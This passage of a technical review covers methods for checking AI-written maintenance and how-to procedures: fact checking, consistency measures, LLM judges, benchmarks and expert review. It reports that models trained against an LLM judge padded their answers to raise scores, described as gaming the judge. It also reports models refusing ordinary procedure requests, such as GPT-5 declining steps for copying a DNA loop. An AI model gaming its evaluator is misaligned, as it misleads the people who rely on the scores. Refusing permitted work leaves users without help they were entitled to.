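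Disorder is the share of event pairs whose order is reversed. The pump guide shares five actions with the manual: isolating the power, cleaning the faces, placing the gasket, seating the cover and tightening the bolts. Five actions make ten pairs, and the guide reverses one of them by putting cleaning before isolating the power. Its disorder is therefore 0.1, which falls in the hardest of the test's four bands. In that band, GPT-4o mini scored 0.59 and FActScore was again at chance. The test used stories, so results may differ for procedures, and stronger models may do better. However, any method that judges each claim alone will miss a wrong order.

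Zheng and colleagues' checker, DoveScore, adds a check on the order of events and outperformed the claim-by-claim methods by more than 8%. For procedures, checking the order itself is too strict, because reversing two independent steps does no harm but produces the same disorder of 0.1. A better claim to check would be "the power is off before anyone touches the sealing faces", but writing it requires knowing which steps depend on which.

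Conditions can get lost in the same way. Suppose the manual gives 120 N·m for dry threads and 90 N·m for oiled ones, and a guide tells the reader to oil the threads and tighten to 120 N·m. Split in two, this instruction becomes a claim that the technician may oil the threads and a claim that the torque is 120 N·m. The manual supports each claim separately but contradicts the combination. *TriQua* (2026) keeps qualifiers attached to the claim they limit, which would preserve the link between the torque and the oil. It warns that checking every component can be too strict and increase false alarms.

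When a task can be done in more than one valid way, the share of supported steps can understate or overstate a guide's quality. If the manual has two people lift the cover and the guide uses a hoist, the step is sound but unsupported, so the score falls and an editor might delete the step. If the manual allows either a gasket or liquid sealant, a guide that uses both has support for each step, but the joint may leak.

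### Adding the required steps as claims

A checker could detect omissions by adding a claim for each required step, such as "the guide tells the reader to release the pressure before opening the pump", and looking for evidence in the guide. If the pump's manual has five steps and the guide omits only the pressure release, its coverage is 80%. *Beyond Precision* (2026) also weights each fact by importance. If the pressure release counts five times as much as each other step, coverage drops to 4/9, or 44%.

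Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, show that this approach helps only partly. They corrected reference notes of medical consultations against the transcripts, then removed a fact from some notes and added or altered one in others. They asked a model to score each flawed note and its sound version, using eight ways of asking. When a fact had been added or altered, the flawed note received the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When a fact had been removed, it did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

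When the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each in the note, it detected 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. The best of the original scoring methods detected 8.3% at a similar false-alarm rate. The hardest omissions to detect were those where the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. For the same reason, a guide that omits the step for releasing pressure could pass if it contains a general warning such as "never open a pressurised pump".

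The list also has to contain the right items. A cruder version with about 62 facts per consultation flagged 98.7% of complete notes, because no real note includes every detail. Two models grading the importance of the same facts agreed barely more than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement rose to 0.66 with a written grading guide and a different pair of models.

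Fox and colleagues could list the required facts because they had the transcript. For instructions, the equivalent is a reference procedure. If the maker's manual is available, a checker can compare the two procedures in full, including the order of the steps and how they depend on each other. Without the manual, a model has to build the list from search results or memory. *Beyond Precision* warns that missing or conflicting evidence can make such a list incomplete, and a model that omitted the pressure release from the guide may also omit it from the list. A general safety checklist covering electricity, pressure, heat and moving parts would catch this omission without a manual, but the checklist is also a simple reference, and it would not include a step peculiar to one pump.

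### Checks that use no source

Some methods use no source and ask the model the same question several times. If the model is guessing, its answers should vary. The agreement filters for citations use the same idea.

Semantic entropy measures the variation in meaning, so it ignores differences in wording. A program collects several answers and groups those that imply each other, such as "120 N·m" and "120 newton metres". If P(C) is the share of answers in group C, then

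semantic entropy = −Σ P(C) ln P(C)

where the sum covers all the groups. Suppose the program asks for the torque of the pump's cover bolts ten times.

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 120 N·m every time | 0 |
| 120 N·m six times, 110 N·m three times, 85 N·m once | 0.90 |
| Ten different torques | 2.30 |
| 120 lb·ft every time | 0 |

The second and third rows would be worth checking against the manual. The first and last have the same score, but only the first is correct. Grouping can also go wrong, because a program that cannot convert units would count 88.5 lb·ft and 120 N·m as a disagreement, although they are the same torque.

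Someone also has to choose the score at which an answer counts as suspect. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) does this with a set of questions that the model answers correctly. Suppose there are 99 such questions, and the answers to three have an entropy at least as high as the new answer's. The new answer gets a p-value of (1 + 3)/(1 + 99), or 0.04, which suggests that it is unusually unstable. The method combines several such scores because each worked well for some models and data sets but poorly for others. It limits the rate of false alarms but gives no guarantee about missed errors.

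### Two industrial studies

Freeman and colleagues applied the idea of stability to industrial work. They tested five methods of prompting GPT-5, running each 100 times on one fixed task. GPT-5 then compared each result with its own answer to the unmodified prompt.

| Method | Task | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the prompt until two answers in a row are similar | Software project plan | 75 | 18 | 7 |
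| Extract the facts from the request, then write from those | Software project plan | 34 | 25 | 41 |
| Divide the work among four specialised prompts | Business software outage | 80 | 19 | 1 |
| Add descriptions and normal ranges to sensor records | Air-conditioning fault | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Add a glossary of acronyms | Building-controls fault | 77 | 22 | 1 |

These figures measure how often a model preferred one of its own answers to another, so they are not error rates, and 100 runs of one prompt don't show how the method would perform on a different fault. Freeman and colleagues point out that the perfect result for sensor records may partly reflect a preference for longer answers. A person who reviewed 20 of those runs agreed that the answers had improved, but found that the judging model penalized wordiness less than an engineer might. The improvement is plausible because this method,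 unlike the first, gives the model facts about the equipment.

The first method stopped when the model rated two successive answers at least 0.85 similar, or after five attempts. This check can miss omissions. Some pairs passed although only one of the two plans included setting up automated building and testing, and Freeman and colleagues note that two similar answers can share the same omission. In a revised version, the model named three flaws in its draft and corrected them. The judge preferred the result in all ten runs, but the model had no source to check against, so all three flaws may have been stylistic.

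The second method failed because extracting the facts from the request often dropped requirements such as monitoring, documentation and security, so the final plan lacked them too. When the model received the original request alongside the extracted facts, the judge preferred its plan in eight of ten runs. Splitting a text into claims can lose information in the same way.

*A Semantic Evaluation Approach for Improving the Reliability of LLM Outputs* (2026), a machining study in seminar proceedings hosted by Purdue University, checks a language model's recommendations against the machine's monitoring data. It uses embeddings to compare each sentence with reference sentences about the machine's condition and with "polarity anchors", which presumably represent opposite meanings. It then labels the sentence "Consistent", "Contradiction" or "Borderline". The anchors may help with negated statements,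 which plain similarity handles badly. However, the researchers tested the method on example sentences they had constructed, so the results can't show how often it would catch a real model's errors. A recommendation can also agree with the sensor readings and still be bad advice.

### When a model repeats its mistakes

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied self-consistent errors, in which a model's main answer and 15 further samples all give the same wrong answer, even if the wording differs. On general-knowledge and science questions, semantic entropy separated errors that varied between samples from correct answers with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors, the AUC was 0.36 to 0.54, which is about chance or worse.

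That drop follows largely from the definition, since answers that never vary have an entropy of zero. Methods without repeated sampling also did worse on self-consistent errors, which is more informative. Asking a model whether its own answer was true had an AUC of 0.67 to 0.85 for varying errors and 0.53 to 0.75 for self-consistent ones. Larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer varying errors, but their self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. Repeated sampling may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors as models improve.

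In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) found a similar pattern with 16 older models on multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B both answered about 35% of a set of medical questions correctly. When the researchers shuffled the options, Llama 2 13B changed its answer on about 60% of the questions and Llama 3 8B on 31%. Two models can therefore have the same accuracy while one repeats its mistakes far more than the other.

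Ganesh and colleagues also tested four detection scores on three sets of questions. The scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of the 12 combinations of score and question set, but between right and wrong answers in only 6. Their conclusion that these methods "detect consistency, not correctness" is slightly too strong, because instability did indicate error in half the combinations. But on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, none of the four scores separated right answers from wrong ones. Models would probably make the same kind of stable error about bad workshop habits that many websites repeat.

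A second model can help detect self-consistent errors, which a model repeats each time it is asked the same question. The larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues trained a small classifier on a second model's internal signals as it processed the first model's answers, and this improved detection in every set-up they tested. Agreement between different models is therefore better evidence than one model's agreement with itself, but models trained on the same document can share its errors. If the pump's old manual is online and the bulletin that lowered the torque to 110 N·m is not, both models may answer 120 N·m every time.

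## Judging a whole procedure with a language model

Scoring claims one at a time gives a perfect mark to a pump guide that omits the pressure release but is otherwise correct. Evaluators can avoid this by using a language model to judge whether following the whole procedure would achieve the goal. Carrying out the procedure would be a more direct test, but, as Chang and colleagues point out, a benchmark can't realistically have someone rewire an electrical panel to check the steps. Their scoring method, How2Score, instead compares the written procedure with a reference procedure.

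### One critical failure fails the procedure

The judge receives the goal, a list of resources such as tools and materials, the reference procedure and the generated steps. It lists every critical failure it finds, with the numbers of the steps involved. Missing actions, harmful extra actions, contradictions and severe vagueness can all count. One critical failure fails the whole procedure, so the score for a set of procedures D is the share in which the judge finds none:

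Score(D) = (1/|D|) × Σ I[J(g, R, S*, Ŝ) = no failure]

Here |D| is the number of procedures, J is the judge's verdict, g is the goal, R the resources, S* the reference steps and Ŝ the generated steps. I equals 1 if the judge finds no failure and 0 otherwise.

The judge's prompt describes the reference as one correct route among possibly several. Harmless extra steps, different wording and changes of order that don't affect the outcome are acceptable. In one of its examples, a guide to shipping a package doesn't mention removing old labels, which is fine because the reader may well be using a new box. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro's procedure for selling a share of a jointly owned flat failed because it left out the 30 days that co-owners have to buy the share themselves.

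Under this rule, the missing pressure release alone should fail the pump guide. The judge should also list the unit error and the instruction to clean before the power is off, but correcting only those two would leave the score unchanged. Such a score is reasonable for deciding whether to release a guide, but it doesn't show an editor whether the guide is improving. The judge would probably miss both false references. Citing a nonexistent ISO standard doesn't prevent anyone from refitting the cover, and the judge can't use a reference procedure taken from section 6.2 of the manual to check what section 6.4 contains.

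### How closely the judges agree with people

To validate the method, Chang and colleagues had three annotators label 200 generated procedures and treated the majority verdict as correct. The annotators' agreement (alpha) was 0.593 for the overall verdict but only 0.307 for the location of the first failure. Of the five models tested as judges, GPT-5 agreed with the majority most often, at 83.0%. This was close to the rate at which individual annotators agreed with their colleagues, which ranged from 84.7% to 88.5%.

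Judging 7,000 procedures with GPT-5 costs about $15. To make the method cheaper and repeatable, Chang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters, How2Judge, on 73,000 of GPT-5's judgements. Rahmani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *STEPBENCH*, built a similar judge called StepEval, using the same definition of a critical failure. They tested it on 200 other procedures, where the annotators' alpha was 0.612. The percentages in the two papers correspond to these counts:

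| Test and judge | Faulty procedures failed (sensitivity) | Sound procedures passed (specificity) | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| How2Score, GPT-5 | 82 of 98 (84%) | 84 of 102 (82%) | 83.0% |
| How2Score, 8B judge | 78 of 98 (80%) | 83 of 102 (81%) | 80.5% |
| StepEval, GPT-5 | 88 of 101 (87%) | 83 of 99 (84%) | 85.5% |
| StepEval, 8B judge | 81 of 101 (80%) | 84 of 99 (85%) | 82.5% |

These rates are good enough for comparing models over thousands of procedures, but a pass is only weak evidence that a single guide is sound. Suppose 20 of 100 guides are faulty and the judge has the rates in the first row of the table. It would fail about 17 of the faulty guides and 14 of the sound ones, so nearly half of its rejections would be wrong. About 3 of the 69 guides that passed would still be faulty. When the verdicts are combined into an overall score, the method in *Robust LLM Evaluation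 with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) accounts for both kinds of judge error in the estimate.

The agreement figures cover only the pass or fail verdict. A judge could reject the pump guide because it specifies a lint-free cloth, miss the pressure release, and still count as correct. The annotators agreed so little on where the first failure occurred that their labels would also be an unreliable standard for testing the judge's list. Anyone using that list to repair a guide should check each entry against the manual. Neither paper gives separate figures for omissions, which were hardest for models to detect in medical notes. Giving the judge the required steps should help, but nobody has measured by how much.

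Judges also differ in strictness. For the same procedures by Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the pass rate was 30.3% with How2Judge, 27.1% with GPT-5 and 15.7% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Four judges ranked the models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the same order, so none ranked its own family higher than the others did. How2Score is therefore more reliable for comparing models scored by the same judge than for estimating the share of procedures that would work. The failure rate of about 70% for the 7B Olmo 3 model came from How2Judge, and a stricter judge would probably have given a higher one.

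### Common failures and the effect of more steps

The benchmark behind these scores, How2Bench, has 7,000 procedures, 500 from each of 14 topics. The model being tested receives the goal, the resources and the required number of steps, and writes one sentence per step. GPT-5 passed 68.0% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 64.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56.1%. The developers of all three models have since released newer ones.

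Chang and colleagues read a small sample of the failures and found five common types:

- a required action is missing, like the 30-day wait
- a step lacks a time, quantity or temperature that the reader needs
- an important value is wrong
- an action is unsafe or impossible
- two steps contradict each other

They do not report how common each type is. Some models also refused to answer, which counts as a failure because a refusal gives the user no instructions. GPT-5, for example, declined to give the steps for copying a loop of DNA. This kind of failure rate therefore differs from a hallucination rate because it includes refusals and omissions and excludes false statements that do not affect the goal.

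The same DNA task shows how uncertain verdicts on vagueness can be. Gemini 2.5 Pro's version, with the unspecified "optimized" program, failed. Claude Opus 4.5's version passed, although it specified only "appropriate cycling conditions" and left out the same settings. In a maintenance guide, "tighten to the appropriate torque" might pass or fail just as unpredictably, so a separate rule that every tightening step must have a value is worth keeping.

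Procedures with more steps fail more often. Across seven models, each additional step in the reference multiplied the odds of passing by about 0.80, after adjusting for topic, number of resources and wordiness. At that rate, a model that passes 60% of five-step procedures (odds of 1.5 to 1) would pass about a third of ten-step procedures (odds of about 0.5 to 1). This is partly because longer procedures tend to be for harder tasks and partly because they have more steps to get wrong. The effect was smallest for GPT-5, at 0.85 per step.

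The topics closest to engineering were among the hardest. Electronics and industrial procedures tended to have lower odds of passing than art and design procedures of the same length. Qwen3-8B's two lowest pass rates were 25.8% on industrial procedures and 26.9% on electronics and hardware, compared with 38.5% overall.

### Longer answers score higher

In early experiments, Chang and colleagues found that a wordier version of a procedure could score higher even when they had tried not to add information. They therefore required one concise sentence per step and gave every model the same examples to follow. Some of the effect remained, and a procedure's odds of passing rose by about 16% when its length increased by 10% of the reference's length.

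The effect became much larger when the judge was used to train models. In this training, called reinforcement learning, a model writes procedures, the judge scores them, and the software adjusts the model to write more procedures like those that scored well. The main runs also rewarded the model for staying close to the length of the reference, which the preliminary runs did not do.

| Model | Score before training | After training, with length reward | After training, without length reward | Length without the reward, relative to the reference |
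|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.3% | 43.5% | 54.4% | 1.34 times |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.5% | 48.6% | 67.0% | 1.53 times |

Without the length reward, a model with 8 billion parameters came within about a point of GPT-5. Chang and colleagues interpret the extra gain as gaming of the judge. They are probably right about much of it, given the earlier result with padded text. But they don't report a human check of the longer procedures, and some of the added words may have improved them by supplying missing temperatures or quantities. The gains made with the length reward are more convincing, because the trained models still scored 7 to 11 points higher than before training when GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the same outputs.

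A company that uses a model judge to compare two chatbots should keep their guides roughly equal in length. Otherwise the wordier chatbot may win, even though its guides may be harder to follow while working at a machine.

### StepBench: five tests with the same procedures

A single pass rate doesn't show whether a model struggles with missing steps, wrong steps or their order. StepBench tests these separately, using 6,885 procedures from wikiHow, a website of how-to articles. The median procedure has four steps. Rahmani and colleagues tested 12 models, two of them in two settings each, on five tasks:

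| Task | What the model has to do | Best score | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | Choose the final step from four options | 78.8% | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Missing step | Choose the step that fills a marked gap, from four options | 78.2% | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Incorrect step | Find a step swapped in from another procedure | 71.1% | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Ordering | Put shuffled steps back in exactly the original order | 63.0% | GPT-5.6 Sol |
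| Next step | Write the step that comes next | 79.7% | GPT-5.6 Sol |

The first four tasks have known answers, so they don't need a judge. StepEval scores the fifth task and a sixth exercise, in which the model writes the whole procedure from the goal alone. In that exercise, 92.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's procedures and 84.5% of Gemini 3 Flash's passed. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which may do better on all of these.

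Finding the incorrect step is the task closest to a checker's work, but it is easier. The prompt states that one step is wrong, so the test can't measure false alarms on sound procedures, and guessing would succeed about a quarter of the time on a four-step procedure. The planted step is also easier to spot because it comes from a different task in the same category, whereas the wrong step in the pump guide is the right action with the wrong unit. A score of 71.1% therefore doesn't show how often a model would detect lb·ft in place of N·m.

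The ordering scores probably make models look worse than they are. GPT-5.6 Sol restored the exact order for 86.8% of two-step procedures but only 33.1% of those with nine or more steps. Nine steps can be arranged in 362,880 ways, and the exact-order score counts swapping two independent steps as a complete failure, even if the swap does no harm. On a measure that gives credit for a nearly correct order, the model scored 76.6 out of 100 for the longest procedures. Neither measure shows whether the model broke a dependency that matters, such as isolating the power before touching the sealing faces.

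Models that did well on the five tasks also tended to write more valid procedures. The rank correlation between task score and whole-procedure validity, where 1 means that the two rankings are identical, was 0.96 for ordering, 0.95 for the last step, 0.93 for the incorrect step, 0.89 for the next step and 0.85 for the missing step. The tasks take few resources to run, so someone choosing a model could use them to make a shortlist.

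The correlations are across models, so they can't be used to tell whether a particular guide is sound. They also arise partly because more capable models tend to do better at everything. Some models don't fit the pattern. Two versions of Qwen3-4B found the incorrect step almost equally often (49.7% and 49.9%), but 11.2% of one version's procedures were valid, compared with 57.3% of the other's. Gemini 3 Flash was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding incorrect steps (71.1% compared with 66.5%) but worse at writing procedures.

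### Lower scores on newer procedures

Rahmani and colleagues repeated the tests on 214 wikiHow procedures published in 2026. After they matched the two sets by topic and number of steps, the share of valid whole procedures was 16.2 percentage points lower on average for the new set. The share fell for every model, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it fell by 15.7 points. Scores fell by 8.3 points on average for ordering and 7.5 for next-step writing, while scores on the other three tasks changed by less than 1.5 points on average.

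The models may have seen the older articles in training, which would explain the drop. Rahmani and colleagues warn that the drop doesn't prove this, because the two sets differ in other ways and the researchers could not verify when GPT-5.6 Sol's training ended. For example, the new goals average 7.1 words and the older ones 10.6, so the new goals give the model less information about what the reference contains. However, matching the sets by goal length instead of number of steps increased the drop to 19.7 points, although the older set had few short goals to compare.

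An experiment by Chang and colleagues suggests that memorisation may explain only part of the drop. They trained two Olmo models on the web pages behind some test procedures, repeating the pages up to ten times. Scores on those procedures rose by at most 3.3 points for the smaller model and 6.1 for the larger one. The comparison is rough, because popular wikiHow articles may appear in training data in more forms than these repeated pages. Whatever the cause of the drop, a score based on old articles could overstate how well a model writes instructions for a new machine.

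### When the reference is wrong or incomplete

Both judges' prompts describe the reference as guaranteed to achieve the goal and tell the judge to rely on outside knowledge as little as possible. This keeps verdicts consistent, but if the reference contains an error, the judge can fail a correct guide or pass a faulty one. The human validation doesn't reliably reveal such errors, because the annotators worked from the same references.

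Chang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 check the How2Bench references, and it accepted 96.6% of them, leaving about 240 in doubt. The check was not independent, because GPT-4.1 had also extracted and rewritten the procedures. Human checks of StepBench were less favourable. GPT-4.1 had removed steps it classified as unnecessary and reordered others, and a majority of three annotators judged the edited version correct for only 81.5% of 200 procedures. Experts had co-written 96.1% of the source articles, so some of the faults may have come from GPT-4.1's editing.

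One How2Bench reference procedure, for servicing a pedestrian turnstile, begins by cutting off the power and opening the cover, but its ten steps never close the cover or restore the power. A generated guide with the same omission would match the reference and could easily pass.

A correct reference answer can still mislead a judge when a task has several good solutions. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested this with news summaries. More of the judge's complaints were correct when it was shown the source article, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. On questions with a single answer, a reference helped. Maintenance procedures include both kinds of task. A cover bolt has one specified torque, but there may be several safe ways to lift the cover. A judge that can read the relevant section of the manual may therefore do better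 without a reference answer.

Access to the source can also matter more than the choice of judge. In another test by Kumar and colleagues, the average of sensitivity and specificity ranged from 0.565 to 0.587 across three judges when they saw only the text, and from 0.775 to 0.795 when they also saw the source. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. A company checking pump guides would probably get more for its money by putting the right manual in the prompt than by using a more expensive judge.

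Feedback from a judge that lacks the necessary material can make a text worse. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise answers that met 84% of their requirements. The revised answers met 70% when the model received feedback from a judge that had not seen the requirements, and 87% when it was told to revise without any feedback.

Even a judge that has the correct reference may ignore it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers to short factual questions with different ones and told 13 models to grade by the new references. With randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by up to 48.7 points, depending on the question set. It often rejected answers that matched the new reference but contradicted what it had learned in training. GPT-5 lost less than 3 points. Plausible replacements caused smaller drops, of up to 22.0 points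 for GPT-4o and 1.3 for GPT-5.

A torque value revised by the manufacturer is like a plausible replacement. If the pump's bulletin lowers the torque from 120 N·m to 110 N·m, a judge that has learned the old value from the manual might reject a guide that gives the new one. Changing the prompt did not solve the problem in Lee and colleagues' tests. They did not test procedures, but their result is a good reason to try a judge on a few revised values before trusting it.

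Without a manual, the judge can write its own answer first and use that as the reference. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that this helped judges recognise wrong answers when their own answer was correct, but judges whose own answer was wrong were more likely to reject correct answers. For an obscure pump, the judge probably lacks the same facts as the model that wrote the guide.

### From everyday tasks to technical trades

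The published agreement rates come from procedures that laypeople can assess. Chang and colleagues deliberately excluded procedures that need specialist knowledge from their 200 validation examples, and StepBench consists mostly of everyday tasks such as making cake flour or blurring the background of a video call. An 83% agreement rate on such tasks doesn't show how well GPT-5 would judge instructions for replacing a bearing.

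The way Chang and colleagues collected procedures also removed much of what makes maintenance difficult. Their software took 351,162 procedures from about 980,000 web pages and discarded any that depended on a named product or had fewer than 5 or more than 15 steps. It would probably discard a procedure for one model of pump. It then rewrote the rest so that each had a single path and contained only actions to perform. "If the gasket is damaged, replace it" would lose its condition, and "do not reuse the gasket" would disappear or become a positive instruction. Such conditions and prohibitions are common in maintenance manuals, and mistakes in them can be dangerous.

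The test conditions also differ from ordinary use. The model receives a list of resources and the exact number of steps, both taken from the reference. A technician asking a chatbot a question would not supply these, and they make the model less likely to invent a tool or skip a stage. But the model is limited to one short sentence per step, which leaves less room for torque values and warnings than a normal answer would. It is hard to tell which effect is larger, so the scores cannot be converted into a failure rate for real maintenance guides. Chang and colleagues warn that, where safety is at stake, a How2Score result cannot replace a review by experts or a trial of the procedure.

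The closest test in a technical trade covers phones, computers and data recovery. Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions*, collected 991 questions from Reddit. Specialists with more than ten years' experience wrote reference solutions, and a second group checked them and revised 31. Six models answered the questions, and GPT-5.4 mini graded the answers for correctness, completeness, practicality and safety. It was given the reference solution only when grading correctness.

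GPT-5.4 did best overall, though the judge was a model from the same family. Phone repair was the hardest subject, and Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 all scored below 0.25 on it on a safety scale from 0 to 1. Rahman and colleagues' reading of Claude's answers suggests that many of the faults were missing or weak warnings about hazards such as batteries and liquid damage. Since the judge graded safety without a reference, these scores depend heavily on how many warnings it required.

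Rahman and colleagues read the low-scoring answers, and the faults they found are more informative than the scores. GPT-5.4 sometimes recommended running disk repair tools before copying a failing drive, which can destroy the data the user wants to save. It also struggled to diagnose damaged circuit boards and overlooked standard electrical tests. Each action may be reasonable in itself but wrong for that device, or recommended in the wrong order.

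Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that a device can have several valid repairs and that the judge may miss technical details. They could not tell how often the judge missed such details, because they manually read only answers it had marked down. They would not have found a dangerous answer that it had scored highly.

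## Review by experts

A technician who has refitted pump covers for years may notice without consulting the manual that the guide omits the pressure release, because experience has taught them to expect trapped pressure. This knowledge is the main reason to pay for an expert review when a mistake could injure someone. But experts miss errors too, and they can overlook most of the false references in a text unless someone asks them to check the references. A review therefore needs rules about what the reviewers check and a way to measure what they miss.

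A good protocol has six steps:

1. Choose reviewers who know the equipment.
2. Hide which model wrote the text.
3. Give the reviewers a written list of error types and a scale for grading severity.
4. Have two reviewers check each text independently.
5. Settle their disagreements against the evidence and record the reasons.
6. Plant known errors in some texts to measure how many the reviewers find.

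Published reviews of AI-written technical text follow some of these steps and skip others, which limits what their results can show.

### Reviewers who know the equipment

A wrong answer about maintenance can sound right to an engineer from another field. In *Evaluating the Performance of ChatGPT in the Automation of Maintenance Recommendations*, Lukens and Ali (2023) gave professional exam questions to two early chatbots, ChatGPT and Google's Bard. The "10% rule" of preventive maintenance requires staff to complete each job within 10% of its interval, so a job due every 100 days has a margin of 10 days. One answer instead described the rule as a guideline to spend about 10% of an asset's replacement value on maintenance. Bard also invented meanings for gas-turbine acronyms that the researchers thought might convince an outsider.

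One of the exams Lukens and Ali used is set by the energy company GE Vernova for new specialists in its monitoring centre. Four of the company's specialists, each with at least 25 years' experience, graded the answers. ChatGPT got 43 of the 63 questions right and Bard got 35, both short of the 80% that applicants need. These chatbots are long out of date, but the way the grading was organised is still a useful example.

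Long experience in a trade does not guarantee knowledge of a particular machine, so at least one reviewer of the pump guide should have worked on that pump or a closely related model. Both reviewers should have the manual and every cited document open. A short qualifying test on texts with known errors is better evidence of skill than a job title. Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA*, studied AI answers about life cycle assessment, which estimates a product's environmental impact from raw materials to disposal. They asked for reviewers with at least five years' experience in the field but had to take people's word for their job histories.

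Reviewers' backgrounds also affect how they rate answers. In *Chiller expert system development by using commercial and open-source large language models* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 83 people rated answers about maintaining industrial chillers, which supply cold water for cooling large buildings. About three-quarters of the raters had roughly two or more years' experience with heating and cooling equipment. Students gave higher marks for helpfulness, while professionals put more weight on accuracy. A panel of mostly students could therefore prefer a chatbot that professionals would reject.

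### Hiding which model wrote the text

Reviewers may mark a text up or down because of its author. Some raters in the Hong Kong fire-code test did this when they knew that an AI had written the answers. Donaldson and colleagues hid the names of the 11 models they tested, but the reviewers knew that all the answers came from AI.

Even when the models' names are removed, differences in layout can affect reviewers' verdicts. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the review page showed the reasoning and the answer as one continuous text. This confused the reviewers, who judged 62.5% of the model's answers inaccurate or misleading, the highest share for any model. Donaldson and colleagues think the display probably caused the model's low marks for explanation, and it may have affected the other verdicts too.

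The organiser of a review should put every procedure into the same layout and remove any reasoning that a technician would not see. It also helps to include some of the company's existing procedures, written by people. Reviewers then can't assume that an AI wrote everything, and the organiser can check whether the AI-written procedures have more errors than the existing ones.

### What ten NASA experts overlooked

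The best evidence for using a written error list comes from *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*. Martin-Boyle and colleagues watched ten scientists and engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center review a model's answers. The experts had between 10 and 45 years of research experience. Each chose three papers they had written and asked twelve questions, nine about individual papers and three about all of them together. The model answered from passages that a search program had retrieved from the papers.

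In a two-hour session, each expert first read the answers, thinking aloud and pointing out any faults. They then went through the answers again with a list of questions, such as whether every detail of a citation was correct, including authors, year, title and DOI, and whether the pages, tables and figures mentioned were real.

The list came from an earlier phase, in which two experts on the research team asked 68 questions about nine of their own papers. The experts and a model developer separately described the faults in the answers, producing 49 labels. They shared 20 of these, while 15 came only from the experts and 14 only from the developer, so a list by one kind of specialist would have left out many of the faults that the other noticed. For example, one answer about a microphone array left out the array's main initial tests. The developer recorded missing information, while the expert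 also saw that the answer had the sequence of tests wrong.

These are some of the results for the ten NASA reviewers:

| Fault in the answers | Experts who noted it when reading freely | Experts who noted it with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Right idea, wrong details | 8 | 2 |
| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Invented numerical data | 1 | 0 |
| Invented page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
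| Invented citation details | 1 | 8 |

The last column seems to count only new observations, which would explain the zeros. The figure of eight is uncertain because the paper's text names only five experts who found invented citation details when using the list, though even five out of ten would be a large increase from one.

On the first reading, all ten experts compared the answers with their papers and were strict about numbers, tables and equations, but only one set out to check the citations. Others found false citations by accident, as when an answer got an expert's own name wrong. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the experts did not know that models often invent citations, and that checking them would have taken too much of the session.

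Some of the improvement may have come from reading the answers twice, because the experts always used the list on the second reading, and no group reread the answers without it. However, a second reading alone should also have exposed more invented numbers and table references, and those counts barely changed. Those errors may have been rarer, but the direct question about citations is the most likely cause of the increase. The table counts experts, not errors, so it can't show what share of the invented details anyone found.

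The study used Mixtral 8x7B, an old open model, so it doesn't show how often current models invent citations, but its findings about reviewers are still useful. These experts had written the papers in question, so they were about as well placed to catch errors as reviewers can be. Someone checking the pump guide has probably never read ISO standards from end to end and would have even less reason to suspect that ISO 94417-2 is false.

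For the pump guide, the list should cover all seven types of error and tell the reviewer what to do. "Open each cited clause and compare it with the step" is harder to skip than "Are the references correct?" Omissions need particular care. When the NASA experts and their teammates asked how a study had been conducted, 44% of the errors in the answers were omissions. This was the highest share for any type of question, though only nine of the 188 questions were of this type. A reviewer should therefore write down the steps the job requires before opening the guide.

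### Grading severity

Reviewers also need a shared scale, because people disagree about what matters in an instruction. Diedrich and colleagues surveyed 52 industry professionals about ten quality features of maintenance instructions and found that their views on the importance of each feature varied widely. Without written definitions, two reviewers could find the same error and grade it differently. A scale for the pump guide could look like this:

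| Grade | Definition | Examples from the pump guide |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Could injure someone, damage the machine or defeat the purpose of the job | No pressure release; cleaning before the power is off; 120 lb·ft |
| Major | Causes delay or rework, or leads the reader to rely on a false permission | The Corvane clamp; reuse of the gasket |
| Minor | Does not affect the work, but needs correcting | The nonexistent ISO standard |

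The grades depend on circumstances. Reusing a gasket would be critical in a pump that handles acid, and a false standard would be at least major in a document that an inspector relies on. Reviewers can't grade warming the cover until an engineer works out its effect on the bolts.

The reviewers should report the errors at each grade and avoid combining them into an average. Herbort, Green and Hinrichsen (2025), in *Automatic Creation of Assembly Instructions by Using Retrieval Augmented Generation*, show why. They had GPT-4o write instructions for putting together a pneumatic device under 16 set-ups, and scored the results from 1 to 4 on six criteria:

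- whether the amount of information suits an inexperienced worker
- completeness
- conciseness
- freedom from error
- ease of understanding
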